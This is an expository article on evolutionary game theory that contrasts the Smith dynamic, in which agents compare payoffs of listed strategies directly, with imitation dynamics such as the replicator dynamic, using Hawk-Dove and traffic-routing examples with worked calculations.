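# The Smith dynamic and imitation dynamics: how agents who compare payoffs directly differ from agents who copy others

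## Population games and the rules by which agents switch strategy

The Smith dynamic and the imitation dynamics are mathematical models of how behaviour changes in a large population whose members repeatedly face the same choice. The standard example is commuters choosing a route to work. Each driver occasionally considers a different route, and how good a route is depends on how many other drivers take it. Both kinds of model belong to evolutionary game theory, which the biologist John Maynard Smith founded to explain animal conflict and economists later used to study human choices. The Smith dynamic is named after a different Smith, the traffic researcher M. J. Smith, who introduced it in 1984 to study highway networks. The best known imitation dynamic is the replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection.

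In both the Smith dynamic and the replicator dynamic, an agent compares her own payoff with that of one alternative strategy and, if the alternative has a higher payoff, switches at a rate proportional to the gain. Under the Smith dynamic, the alternative can be any strategy available to her, while under the replicator dynamic, read as a model of imitation, it is a strategy she sees another agent using.

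### The game

In Sandholm's (2015) *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, a population game has a finite list of strategies, numbered 1 to n, and a large number of small, anonymous agents, each of whom uses one strategy at a time. The population state is x = (x_1, …, x_n), where x_i is the share of agents who use strategy i and the shares sum to 1. The payoff function F gives each strategy i a payoff F_i(x) that varies continuously with the state. This payoff is defined even when x_i is zero, just as an empty road still has a travel time.

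A state is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could gain by switching alone. In symbols, x is a Nash equilibrium if

x_i > 0 implies F_i(x) ≥ F_j(x) for every strategy j.

At a Nash equilibrium, all strategies in use earn the same payoff, and no unused strategy would earn more. Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

The Hawk-Dove game is a convenient example with two strategies. In the version that Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes, two animals contest a resource, and each either displays (Dove) or escalates (Hawk). Let the resource be worth 2 and an injury cost 4. Two Doves split the resource and get 1 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all 2 and leaves nothing. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, which comes to −1 on average. If the animals meet in random pairs, the expected payoffs are

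F_H(x) = 2x_D − x_H and F_D(x) = x_D.

The advantage of Hawk over Dove is F_H − F_D = x_D − x_H = 1 − 2x_H, which is zero only when half the population are Hawks. That state is the only Nash equilibrium. If everyone is a Dove, an agent who switches to Hawk would earn 2 instead of 1, and if everyone is a Hawk, an agent who switches to Dove would earn 0 instead of −1.

Hawk-Dove belongs to the anti-coordination games, in which each strategy is the better reply to the other. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, give the equilibrium for any such game. Let the first strategy earn a against itself and b against the second, and let the second earn c against the first and d against itself, with a < c and d < b. The equilibrium share of the first strategy is then

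p = (b − d) / (c − a + b − d).

With a = −1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1, this again gives one half. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) applies the same mathematics to firms that either develop a new product or stay with the technology they have. Payoffs don't have to come from random pairs or be linear in the shares. In traffic models, for example, the payoff of a route is minus its total delay, and delay on a road typically rises steeply once the road is congested.

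### How agents revise

The definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how a population would reach it. The traditional explanation assumes that players understand the whole game and correctly anticipate what everyone else will do, which Sandholm finds too demanding for games with many participants. Evolutionary models make the weaker assumptions that agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally (inertia) and respond to current conditions without forecasting (myopia). These assumptions support each other, because if everyone else adjusts slowly, a strategy that has a high payoff today will probably still have one tomorrow.

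The model gives each agent a random alarm clock. The waiting times between rings are independent and exponentially distributed, with an average of R rings per unit of time. Each ring is a revision opportunity, at which an agent using strategy i switches to strategy j with probability ρ_ij/R and otherwise keeps i. ρ_ij is called the conditional switch rate from i to j. The revision protocol is the rule that assigns a rate to every pair of strategies, given the current payoffs and state. R must be at least the total rate of switching out of any strategy, so that the probabilities never add up to more than 1, but is otherwise arbitrary.

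The exponential clock is memoryless, so an agent who revised a moment ago is as likely to revise in the next minute as one who has not revised for a week. Kara, Martins and Arcak (2022), in *Population Games With Erlang Clocks*, point out that this assumption does not suit strategies made up of several sub-tasks, all of which an agent must finish before she can reconsider. A courier halfway through a round would be an example. They give each sub-task its own exponential duration, so the total time between revisions follows an Erlang distribution, which changes the equations.

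### From single switches to an equation

Take N agents in state x and follow them for a short time dt. Each clock rings R dt times on average, so the Nx_i agents who use strategy i receive about Nx_i R dt revision opportunities between them. A fraction ρ_ij/R of these lead to strategy j. The expected number of agents who move from i to j is therefore

Nx_i R dt × ρ_ij/R = Nx_i ρ_ij dt.

The clock rate has cancelled, which is why its value did not matter.

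Strategy i gains agents from every other strategy j, in total N Σ_j x_j ρ_ji dt, where Σ_j means the sum over all j. It loses N x_i Σ_j ρ_ij dt. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N and by dt gives the rate at which the share x_i changes, written ẋ_i:

ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij.

This differential equation is the mean dynamic. The first sum is the inflow into strategy i, and the second term is the outflow from it. Every agent who leaves one strategy joins another, so the shares always sum to 1. A strategy without users has no outflow, so no share can become negative. If the right-hand side is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, then each starting state has exactly one path forward.

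The mean dynamic describes expected motion, whereas a real population of N agents moves in random jumps of size 1/N. The law of large numbers connects the two. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) gives the intuition for a process that takes one such step every 1/N units of time. When N is large, even a brief interval contains many steps, and the jump probabilities hardly change from one step to the next, so the randomness averages out.

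The exact result goes back to a theorem Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970. For any fixed time horizon T and tolerance ε, the probability that the population stays within ε of the solution of the mean dynamic from time 0 to T approaches 1 as N grows.

Kurtz's theorem does not establish how large N must be. Benaïm and Weibull showed in 2003 that for large N the chance of straying by ε or more is at most 2e^(−cε²N), where c is a positive constant. Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, derived a bound with every constant written out. Its main term is proportional to 1/N but grows exponentially with the time horizon T, so guaranteeing a close approximation with this bound may require a far larger population over a long horizon than over a short one.

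The approximation does not hold over infinite time. If all the switch rates are positive, a finite population will repeatedly visit every possible state, wherever the solution of the equation settles. Finite populations also keep fluctuating around a rest point. In a Hawk-Dove simulation in *An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018), the share of Hawks had a standard deviation of 0.113 with 20 agents and 0.011 with 2,000.

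### Where the candidate comes from

Izquierdo and colleagues split a revision into three stages, in which the agent obtains one or more candidate strategies, finds out their payoffs, and chooses. The rules behind the Smith dynamic and the replicator dynamic differ only in how the agent obtains the candidate. Under both rules, she compares the expected payoff of a single candidate with that of her current strategy, and if the candidate's is higher, she switches with probability proportional to the difference.

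Under a direct protocol she picks it from the list of available strategies, whether or not anyone uses it. Under an imitative protocol she meets a random member of the population, and the candidate is whatever that person is using. The chance of meeting someone who uses strategy j is x_j, so the imitative switch rate contains x_j as a factor:

| | Direct protocol | Imitative protocol |
|---|---|---|
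| Source of the candidate | The list of strategies | A randomly met agent |
| Switch rate from i to j | ρ_ij = [F_j − F_i]+ | ρ_ij = x_j[F_j − F_i]+ |
| Mean dynamic | Smith dynamic | Replicator dynamic |

Here [u]+ is the positive part of u, which equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The imitative rule in the table is called pairwise proportional imitation. Its factor x_j reflects whom the agent happens to meet, and Sandholm notes that the agent does not need to know its value.

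Suppose that 20% of the population in the Hawk-Dove game are Hawks. Hawks then earn 1.4 and Doves 0.8, a difference of 0.6. Under the direct protocol, a Dove becomes a Hawk at rate 0.6. Under the imitative protocol, the rate is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because only one in five random meetings is with a Hawk. Doves make up 80% of the population, so the share of Hawks grows at a rate of 0.48 in the direct case and 0.096 in the imitative one. If Hawks are only 1% of the population, the payoff difference and the direct switch rate both rise to 0.98, while the imitative switch rate falls to 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098.

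Comparing these numbers as speeds requires care. To turn a payoff difference into a probability, a modeller has to divide it by the largest difference the game allows, which is 3 in this example. An agent who picks evenly among the n − 1 strategies other than her own also considers any particular one with probability 1/(n − 1). The textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* includes both factors. It multiplies the replicator dynamic by 1/(M − m), where M and m are the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and the Smith dynamic by 1/((n − 1)(M − m)). Theoretical work usually drops such constants because they change how fast a population moves along its path, not the path itself. The comparison above is fair because n − 1 equals 1 with two strategies, but with ten strategies the direct rates would first have to be divided by nine.

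Each formula in the table is the simplest member of a larger class. Imitative protocols have the form ρ_ij = x_j r_ij, where r_ij, the conditional imitation rate, is the rate at which an agent copies a j-user once she has met one. The sampling factor x_j can stay the same while r_ij varies. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019), for instance, studies agents who copy whenever the person they meet did better in an actual match, however small the margin. Sandholm also requires that if j's payoff is at least as high as i's, the net rate of imitation from any strategy k to j must be at least the net rate from k to i. Pairwise proportional imitation meets this condition because its net rate from k to j is F_j − F_k.

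Direct protocols have no equally settled definition. Bielawski and colleagues, who call them "innovative", require the switch rate from i to j to be positive exactly when j has a higher payoff than i. They concede that this is restrictive. When there are three or more strategies, an agent who always switches to the best one can violate the condition, because she never switches to a strategy that is better than her own but not the best. They report a looser usage, in which a better strategy may gain users even if it currently has none. Sandholm used "evaluative" for the same idea in 2007. The word "innovative" can mislead in applications such as the one by Falniowski and Pliś, where innovating is one of the firms' two strategies. A firm that starts innovating by copying an innovator is still following an imitative protocol.

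### What a modeller has to decide

The modeller first specifies the game, which consists of the available strategies and the payoff to each in every state. The list of strategies needs more thought under a direct protocol, because agents may choose any strategy on it, including ones nobody has ever tried. Under an imitative protocol, the initial state matters in a similar way because it determines which strategies agents can copy. The modeller next sets the population size and the period of interest, which together determine whether a differential equation reasonably approximates the random process. The modeller then specifies how revision opportunities arise, for example by exponential clocks.

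The last thing to specify is the revision protocol, which has three stages, each requiring a decision. The first is whether the candidate strategy comes from the list of strategies or from another agent. The second is whether the agent learns a strategy's expected payoff or only the result of a single match. The third is how a payoff difference translates into a probability of switching. Once these are decided, the mean dynamic follows by substitution.

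Working back from an equation to a rule is less reliable, because different rules can produce the same equation. The textbook chapter *Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists six models of individual behaviour that all have the replicator dynamic as their mean dynamic, up to a constant factor in speed. In two of them the agent ignores her own payoff, and in another two she ignores the payoff of the person she copies.

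## Choosing the rule: what agents must know and where they look

A modeller seldom knows which protocol people follow, but can ask whether they could plausibly apply a given one. Sandholm ranks protocols by the information they require. The least demanding ones use a single payoff, either the agent's own or the candidate's, and slightly more demanding ones use both. Protocols that use the current payoffs of all strategies require more. The most demanding ones use further information, such as the population's average payoff, which depends on how many agents use each strategy.

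The table places six protocols on this scale. K is a constant large enough to keep the rates positive, and F̄ = Σ_k x_k F_k is the average payoff.

| Protocol | Switch rate from i to j | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | x_j(K − F_i) | Her own payoff |
| Imitation of success | x_j(K + F_j) | The candidate's payoff |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | x_j[F_j − F_i]+ | Both payoffs |
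| Smith | [F_j − F_i]+ | Both payoffs |
| Best response | 1 if j pays most, otherwise 0 | All payoffs |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) | [F_j − F̄]+ | The candidate's payoff and the population average |

For the imitative rules, the last column covers only the decision that follows a meeting. The meeting itself counts as free.

### Three imitation rules with one equation

Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, which Björnerstedt and Weibull introduced in 1996, an agent compares her own payoff with an aspiration level K. The further she falls short, the more readily she copies whoever she meets, without looking at that person's payoff. Under Hofbauer's imitation of success (1995), she looks only at the other person's payoff. Under pairwise proportional imitation, due to Helbing (1992) and Schlag (1998), she looks at both payoffs.

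All three lead to the replicator dynamic. For any imitative protocol ρ_ij = x_j r_ij, the mean dynamic is

ẋ_i = x_i Σ_j x_j (r_ji − r_ij).

Under dissatisfaction, r_ji − r_ij = (K − F_j) − (K − F_i) = F_i − F_j. Under imitation of success, it is (K + F_i) − (K + F_j), which is again F_i − F_j. Under pairwise proportional imitation, it is [F_i − F_j]+ − [F_j − F_i]+, which also equals F_i − F_j because one of the two terms is always zero. Summing over j gives ẋ_i = x_i(F_i − F̄).

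Imitation rules that lead to this equation can differ greatly in how often agents switch. In the Hawk-Dove game with 20% Hawks, Hawks earn 1.4 and Doves 0.8. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction with K = 3, Doves switch to Hawk at a total rate of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.352, and Hawks switch to Dove at 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.6 = 0.256. The corresponding rates are 0.544 and 0.448 under imitation of success with K = 2, and 0.096 and zero under pairwise proportional imitation. The share of Hawks grows at 0.096 in every case, but total switching varies about tenfold.

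The rules still differ at equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, point out that agents who follow the dissatisfaction or success rule keep switching even when all strategies earn the same, whereas agents who follow pairwise proportional imitation stop. A modeller could therefore tell these rules apart from records of individual choices, but not from population shares alone.

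### The average payoff and the best reply

Brown and von Neumann introduced the BNN dynamic in 1950 for symmetric zero-sum games, and Nash used a discrete-time version the following year to prove that equilibria exist. Game theorists then forgot it for about forty years. Its mean dynamic is

ẋ_i = [F_i − F̄]+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F̄]+.

The agent draws a candidate from the list of strategies, as under the Smith protocol, but compares the candidate's payoff with the population average instead of her own. This can make her worse off. Suppose three strategies pay 3, 2 and 0, and the average is 1. An agent who earns 3 switches at rate 1 to the strategy that pays 2, because 2 exceeds the average by 1.

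To work out the average payoff, an agent would need to know every strategy's payoff and the share of the population using each one. Sandholm doubts that agents could easily learn the average unless a planner announced it. In some settings the average is public. Investors, for example, can look up what the average fund earned, but a commuter doesn't usually know the average delay across a whole city.

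A best-responding agent doesn't need to know usage shares or exact payoffs, only which strategy pays most. But to find that out, she has to consider every strategy and get the ranking right even when two payoffs are almost equal.

### Why continuity is an information condition

A protocol is continuous if small changes in payoffs or in the population state produce only small changes in the switch rates. Continuity limits how precisely agents must know payoffs and the state. In the Hawk-Dove game, the advantage of Hawk over Dove is 1 − 2x_H. Best-responding agents who revise all choose Hawk when 49.9% of the population plays Hawk, and all choose Dove at 50.1%. A best-responding agent who misjudges the payoff difference by 0.01 can choose wrongly anywhere between 49.5% and 50.5%. Under the Smith protocol, the same error changes her switch rate by at most 0.01.

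Out-of-date information has a similar effect. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (2005) models drivers who read travel times from a bulletin board that refreshes only periodically. If drivers always switch to the better alternative, traffic oscillates however often the board refreshes. They can avoid the oscillation by switching with a probability that depends on the time saved.

An example with two roads shows why. The first road is better by 1 − 2x when a share x of drivers uses it, and each driver revises once on average between updates. If 40% start on the first road and every revising driver takes the road that the board lists as better, the share is 78% at the next update, then 29%, then 74%, and it eventually alternates between about 73% and 27%. More frequent updates make the swings smaller but never remove them. If revising drivers instead switch with probability equal to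 the posted gain, the share goes from 40% to 50.9% and then to 50.0%. But the share would also start to swing under this rule if drivers revised more than twice on average between updates.

Whether a rule is continuous is a separate question from how many payoffs an agent must know. For example, if an agent copies anyone whose strategy has a higher expected payoff, however small the difference, she needs to know only two payoffs, but her switch rate jumps at the point where they are equal.

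### One candidate at a time

The Smith protocol assigns a positive switching rate to every strategy that is better than the agent's own, but it does not require the agent to survey every strategy at each revision. The wording in recent papers can suggest that it does. Bielawski and colleagues, for example, write that agents compare their payoffs with those from "other strategies (used or not)", and Falniowski and Pliś use nearly the same phrase.

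She needs only two payoffs at each revision, her own and that of one other strategy. Suppose she earns 1 and the three other strategies pay 2, 3 and 0. The Smith rates are then 1, 2 and 0. She draws one of the three with equal chance, learns its payoff and, if it is higher than hers, switches with probability equal to one third of the gain. She therefore moves to the strategy that pays 2 with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and to the one that pays 3 with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Otherwise she stays. These probabilities are in the same 1 to 2 ratio as the rates, although she looked at only one alternative. The formula describes the average over many such draws. If she knew all the payoffs, it would be odd for her ever to choose the strategy that pays 2 over the one that pays 3.

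Imitators find a good strategy sooner than direct searchers only if enough agents already use it. A direct searcher looks at strategy j more often than an imitator does when j's population share x_j is below 1/(n − 1), and less often when it is above. If only one of 100 alternatives is an improvement, a direct searcher needs 100 revisions on average to find it. An imitator needs 20 on average if 5% of the population already use it, but will never find it if nobody does.

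A long list of strategies can slow a population down. In *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games*, Anderson (2025) calls it "choice paralysis" when no single speed of convergence holds for every number of strategies. He shows that this happens when switch rates fall as more strategies become available, and he constructs a game in which every finite version converges to equilibrium but the version with infinitely many strategies stays stuck away from it. A longer list need not have this effect, for example when the strategies are prices and a finer list mostly adds near-copies of prices already on it. Anderson proves that under mild conditions, which the Smith dynamic satisfies in typical games, the population's path over any finite period approaches its path under continuous choice as the list gets finer.

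Imitators need not consider strategies in proportion to their use. Mertikopoulos and Viossat study agents who sometimes meet several people before deciding whom to copy. Suppose there are two strategies, one of them used by 10% of the population, and an agent meets three people. If she notes which strategies she has seen and picks one of them at random, she considers the rarer strategy with probability 13.6%. If she considers only what the majority of the three are doing, the probability is 2.8%. Both rules are forms of imitation, since she can never consider a strategy she hasn't seen, but neither fits the standard definition, in which the probability equals the strategy's population share, x_j. Mertikopoulos and Viossat regard that definition as a legacy of the replicator dynamic's origin in biology.

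### Learning what an unused strategy would pay

The Smith protocol requires an agent to know no more payoffs than pairwise proportional imitation does, and Sandholm rates the data requirements of both families as weak. This assessment leaves out that an agent using the Smith protocol must also know which strategies exist and be able to find out the payoff of whichever one she draws, even if nobody is using it.

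*Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* (2021) studies a class of protocols that includes Smith's and observes that, "other than knowledge of the payoff of the available strategies", agents need no information about the population state or other agents' choices. How realistic such a protocol is depends largely on whether agents can know those payoffs.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Sandholm calls a protocol reactive if it depends on the game only through current payoffs, and prospective if agents must know enough about the payoff functions to reason about situations that haven't occurred. The Smith protocol is formally reactive, because F_j(x) is the payoff to strategy j in the current state. But if nobody uses strategy j, nobody is receiving that payoff. An agent who can't look it up or try the strategy has to work it out, which takes the kind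 of knowledge that prospective protocols require.

Traffic is the most favourable case for comparing payoffs directly. A navigation service can post a travel time for every route, and it can calculate the time for an empty route from its length and speed limit. Drivers on the same route at the same hour have roughly the same delay, so one number per route is enough. One extra driver barely changes the delay, so the posted time is very close to what a driver would experience if she switched to that route.

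Reports from former users are less reliable because a strategy's payoff depends on what everyone else is doing, and someone who gave it up last year can report only the payoff it had in last year's population.

The remaining option is to try the strategy. The learners in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) sample a strategy close to their current one, play it against their opponent, and keep or reject it according to the payoffs they observe. They don't need to know the opponent's strategy. Trying a new route risks only one slow journey, but a farmer has to commit a field for a season to try a new crop, so for her trying it differs little from switching to it.

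In some small games, an agent can calculate what another strategy would earn without trying it. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) uses a rule called introspection dynamics, in which a player compares her current payoff with what the other strategy would have earned if her co-player's action had stayed the same. To do this, she has to know the payoffs of the game and what her co-player did.

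An imitator avoids much of this trouble. By meeting someone who uses a strategy, she learns that it exists and, if the other person is candid, its payoff. Under the dissatisfaction rule, she doesn't need to ask about the payoff. But any payoff she sees is someone else's. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) argues that introspection suits a population of unlike individuals better, because players consider whether a strategy would work for them rather than for another player. An imitator must also be able to copy what she sees. In repeated games, strategies are plans for responding to the other player, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* notes that a player might not be able to infer such a plan from watching it. For example, someone who always cooperates and someone who cooperates until betrayed look the same until the first betrayal.

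The Smith protocol demands little of agents who know their options and can look up or easily test each one, as commuters often can. If people learn about options mainly by seeing others use them, as with a new farming technique, an imitative rule demands less of them than the Smith protocol does.

### Average payoffs and single matches

In both dynamics, agents compare expected payoffs. But in a game of random matches, an agent normally observes only individual results, and the two rules behave very differently when agents compare those instead.

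*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* contains a game that shows the difference. Strategy A yields 10 against another A-user and 0 against a B-user, while strategy B always yields 3. If a share x of the population uses A, A's expected payoff is 10x, so A does better than B on average when more than 30% of the population uses it. The table shows when A gains users under different rules. The result for direct choice with single matches comes from substituting this game into the general formula in *Mean Dynamics*.

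| How the agent finds the candidate | What she compares | A gains users when its share is |
|---|---|---|
| Meets another agent | Expected payoffs, switching in proportion to the gain | Above 30% |
| Meets another agent | Single results, switching in proportion to the gain | Above 30% |
| Draws from the list | Expected payoffs, switching in proportion to the gain (Smith) | Above 30% |
| Draws from the list | Single results, switching in proportion to the gain | Above 0% |
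| Meets another agent | Single results, switching whenever the other's is higher | Above 50% |

Proportional imitation gives the replicator dynamic whether agents see average payoffs or single results. A-users meet B-users at the same rate, x(1 − x), as B-users meet A-users, so subtracting the outflow from the inflow combines the lucky and unlucky results into the difference in average payoffs.

Under the direct rule they do not. Suppose 20% use A. The 80% who use B try out A when they revise, and one trial in five yields 10, a gain of 7 over B's 3, so the inflow is 0.8 × 0.2 × 7 = 1.12. The 20% who use A compare their last result with B's 3, and four in five of them just received 0, so the outflow is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48. A spreads although its average payoff is only 2, because many more agents can have a lucky trial of A than can be disappointed by it. Under the Smith dynamic, A's share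 would fall from the same starting point.

A modeller who applies the Smith dynamic to a game of random matches assumes that agents can learn average payoffs. One trial against a random opponent is not enough for this, but agents could, for instance, run trials long enough to even out the luck. Posted travel times give drivers this information almost automatically.

The last row of the table is the ordinal rule that *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* studies. An agent who follows it doesn't know the game, the list of strategies or the population state, and she keeps no record of the past. She doesn't even need to know by how much the other person did better. The equation for this game is

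ẋ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

where x is the share using A. At 40%, A earns 4 on average against B's 3, but it still loses users. Six in ten A-users have just received 0 and will copy any B-user they meet, while a B-user will copy only the four in ten A-users who have just received 10. Raising the prize from 10 to 1,000 would leave the threshold at 50%, even though A would then be better on average at any share above 0.3%.

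*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* proves that if the game has only two distinct payoffs, such as winning and losing, the ordinal rule produces the replicator dynamic up to a constant factor in speed, because every improvement is then the same size. The mean dynamic has no jumps even though each agent's decision is all-or-nothing, because the chance of meeting someone with a better result changes gradually with the population shares.

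### "Pairwise comparison" and the two Smiths

In economics, "pairwise comparison dynamics" refers to the direct class that contains the Smith dynamic, in which agents compare two strategies. In biology, the phrase usually refers to imitation, where the comparison is between two individuals. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, for example, uses a "pairwise comparison process" in which a player picks a random role model and may copy it.

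The decision rules often differ too. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, an agent with payoff f_A copies one with payoff f_B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision. With β = 1, the value used in the main analysis, she copies someone who earns 0.6 more than she does with probability 0.65, and someone who earns 0.6 less with probability 0.35. Economists' pairwise comparison protocols never allow a switch to a worse strategy.

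Biological models often add mutation, in which a player occasionally adopts a random strategy. Like the Smith protocol, mutation introduces unused strategies, but the player doesn't check the new strategy's payoff before adopting it. Introspection dynamics is the closest to the Smith protocol in this literature, because a player compares the payoff of their current strategy with that of a candidate, usually drawn from the full set of strategies.

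Michael J. Smith's equation is a different one from the Maynard Smith replicator dynamic, which bears John Maynard Smith's name:

ẋ_i = x_i(F_i − F̄) / F̄.

The adjusted replicator dynamic describes agents who keep sampling others until they find one to copy, accepting each with a probability proportional to that agent's payoff, which must be positive. It equals the ordinary replicator dynamic divided by the population's average payoff, so in a single population it follows the same paths at a different speed. When several populations interact, such as buyers and sellers, dividing by each population's own average changes their relative speeds, and an equilibrium that is stable under one dynamic may be unstable under the other.

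## Writing down the Smith dynamic and computing with it

### From the two protocols to the two equations

To turn a protocol into an equation, a modeller substitutes its switch rates into the mean dynamic,

ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij.

Under the Smith protocol, agents leave strategy i for j at rate ρ_ij = [F_j − F_i]+. Exchanging the indices gives the rate at which they come from j to i, ρ_ji = [F_i − F_j]+. The result is the Smith dynamic:

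ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j[F_i − F_j]+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F_i]+.

The terms in this equation don't cancel. If strategy i has a higher payoff than j, the pair adds x_j(F_i − F_j) to the growth of i. If j has the higher payoff, the pair subtracts x_i(F_j − F_i). In both cases the payoff difference is multiplied by the share of the strategy with the lower payoff, because only its users want to switch. That share is x_j in the first case and x_i in the second, so it can't be taken outside the sum.

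Pairwise proportional imitation has ρ_ij = x_j[F_j − F_i]+ and ρ_ji = x_i[F_i − F_j]+. Substituting these gives

ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j x_i[F_i − F_j]+ − x_i Σ_j x_j[F_j − F_i]+.

Now every term contains both x_i and x_j, so the two sums combine:

ẋ_i = x_i Σ_j x_j ([F_i − F_j]+ − [F_j − F_i]+).

The expression in parentheses equals F_i − F_j, as in the comparison of imitation rules above, so the positive parts disappear:

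ẋ_i = x_i Σ_j x_j(F_i − F_j) = x_i(F_i Σ_j x_j − Σ_j x_j F_j).

The shares sum to 1, and the last sum is the average payoff F̄, which leaves the replicator dynamic:

ẋ_i = x_i(F_i − F̄).

This is possible because of a property Sandholm calls inflow-outflow symmetry. Under imitation, the rates of switching from j to i and from i to j are both proportional to x_i x_j, because a switch in either direction requires a user of i and a user of j to meet. Under the Smith protocol, a switch requires only one agent, so its rate is proportional to the share of the strategy she leaves.

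The symmetry also saves work, because a single comparison of two strategies shows which way agents switch between them. The Smith dynamic therefore takes 45 comparisons for ten strategies, one for each pair. The replicator dynamic needs only each strategy's payoff and the average payoff.

An example with three strategies shows that the two equations can disagree about more than speed.

| Strategy | Payoff | Share | Growth under Smith | Growth under the replicator |
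|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | −2.0 | −0.45 |
| B | 2 | 30% | −0.1 | +0.03 |
| C | 4 | 20% | +2.1 | +0.42 |

Suppose strategies A, B and C have shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and pay 1, 2 and 4. Under the Smith dynamic, B gains 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from A and loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to C, so it shrinks. The replicator dynamic multiplies each flow by the share of the strategy that agents are moving to. B then gains 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and loses 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so it grows. Under the replicator dynamic, any strategy in use that pays more than the average grows, and B pays 2 when the average is 1.9. Under the Smith dynamic, a strategy that pays more than the average can still shrink if agents leave it for better strategies faster than others join it from worse ones.

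With only two strategies, the Smith and replicator dynamics always move the population in the same direction. The Smith dynamic is ẋ = (1 − x)d and the replicator dynamic is ẋ = x(1 − x)d, where x is the share of the better strategy and d is its payoff advantage.

### Smith's drivers

Smith, a mathematician at the University of York, studied how traffic moves between routes from day to day, and he did not derive his equation from a protocol. In *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*, Smith (1984) modelled drivers who switch to routes with lower travel costs and proved that, under a condition on those costs, traffic converges to equilibrium.

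Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, later explained the model's purpose. Traffic is unlikely to stay at an unstable equilibrium, so planners need to know which equilibria are stable and, if there are several, which one traffic will reach from its present state. Smith also wanted to study whether a temporary change to traffic signals could move traffic from one equilibrium to a better one.

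Smith and Mounce explain the formula with two routes, of which route 1 currently costs more. If every driver on route 1 changed to route 2 the next day, traffic would often swing back and forth. They assume instead that the number who change increases with the number of drivers on route 1 and with the cost difference. The simplest formula with both properties is a product,

k × X_1 × (C_1 − C_2),

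where X_1 is the flow on route 1, C_1 and C_2 are the costs, and k is a positive constant. This is a modelling choice and not a measurement. Smith and Mounce say that even in this simple case the rate of adjustment is uncertain, and that there is "much room for empirical studies".

With k = 1 and payoffs equal to minus costs, the product equals the Smith dynamic's term x_j[F_i − F_j]+. Dividing it by the number of drivers on the costlier route gives the switching rate of each driver there, which is the payoff difference. The individual rule and the traffic formula therefore describe the same model.

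Traffic researchers later named the model the proportional-switch adjustment process. According to Smith and Watling (2016), in *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, Yang and Zhang showed in 2009 that many models of rerouting belong to a general class called rational behaviour adjustment processes. In game theory, Sandholm reached Smith's equation by looking for a rule that uses as few payoffs as pairwise proportional imitation but also lets agents choose unused strategies.

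Sandholm also placed the equation in the wider class of pairwise comparison dynamics, in which switch rates need not be proportional to the gain. For instance, drivers could switch at a rate equal to the square of the time saved. A modeller who can't defend exact proportionality can still use the results that hold for the whole class.

The model has a weakness when routes share roads. Smith and Mounce credit He and colleagues with pointing out in 2010 that the model adjusts traffic unnaturally in a network where drivers make two choices in a row. Suppose drivers first choose between roads A and B, then between roads C and D. The travel cost is 1 higher on A than on B, and 1 higher on C than on D. Half the drivers take each road at each choice.

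If everyone on A continues on C, they can save 1 by changing one road and 2 by changing both, so they leave A at a total rate of 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5. If instead everyone on A continues on D and everyone on B continues on C, the only better route for drivers on A is B followed by D, which saves 1, so they leave A at a rate of 0.5. The rate is three times as high in the first case, even though each road has the same traffic and cost in both. Smith and Mounce avoid such problems by letting traffic move between the exits at each junction instead of between whole routes.

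### Two routes with numbers

Smith and Watling use a network with two parallel routes and a total demand of 3. If x_1 and x_2 are the flows, the costs are

c_1 = 5 + x_1²/2 and c_2 = 10 + x_2²/4.

Start with 2 units of traffic on route 1 and 1 unit on route 2. Route 1 costs 5 + 2 = 7 and route 2 costs 10 + 0.25 = 10.25, so a driver on route 2 would save 3.25 by changing. Under the Smith dynamic, the flow on route 1 grows at a rate of

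1 × 3.25 = 3.25.

Under the replicator dynamic, a driver on route 2 must also meet someone who uses route 1. Two thirds of all drivers do, so the rate is

1 × 2/3 × 3.25 ≈ 2.17.

Each term of the replicator dynamic contains a flow and a meeting probability. The probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the factor has to be the share, 2/3, and not the flow, 2. Each term of the Smith dynamic contains one flow and no meeting probability, so the equation has the same form whether a modeller measures traffic in shares, vehicles or thousands of vehicles.

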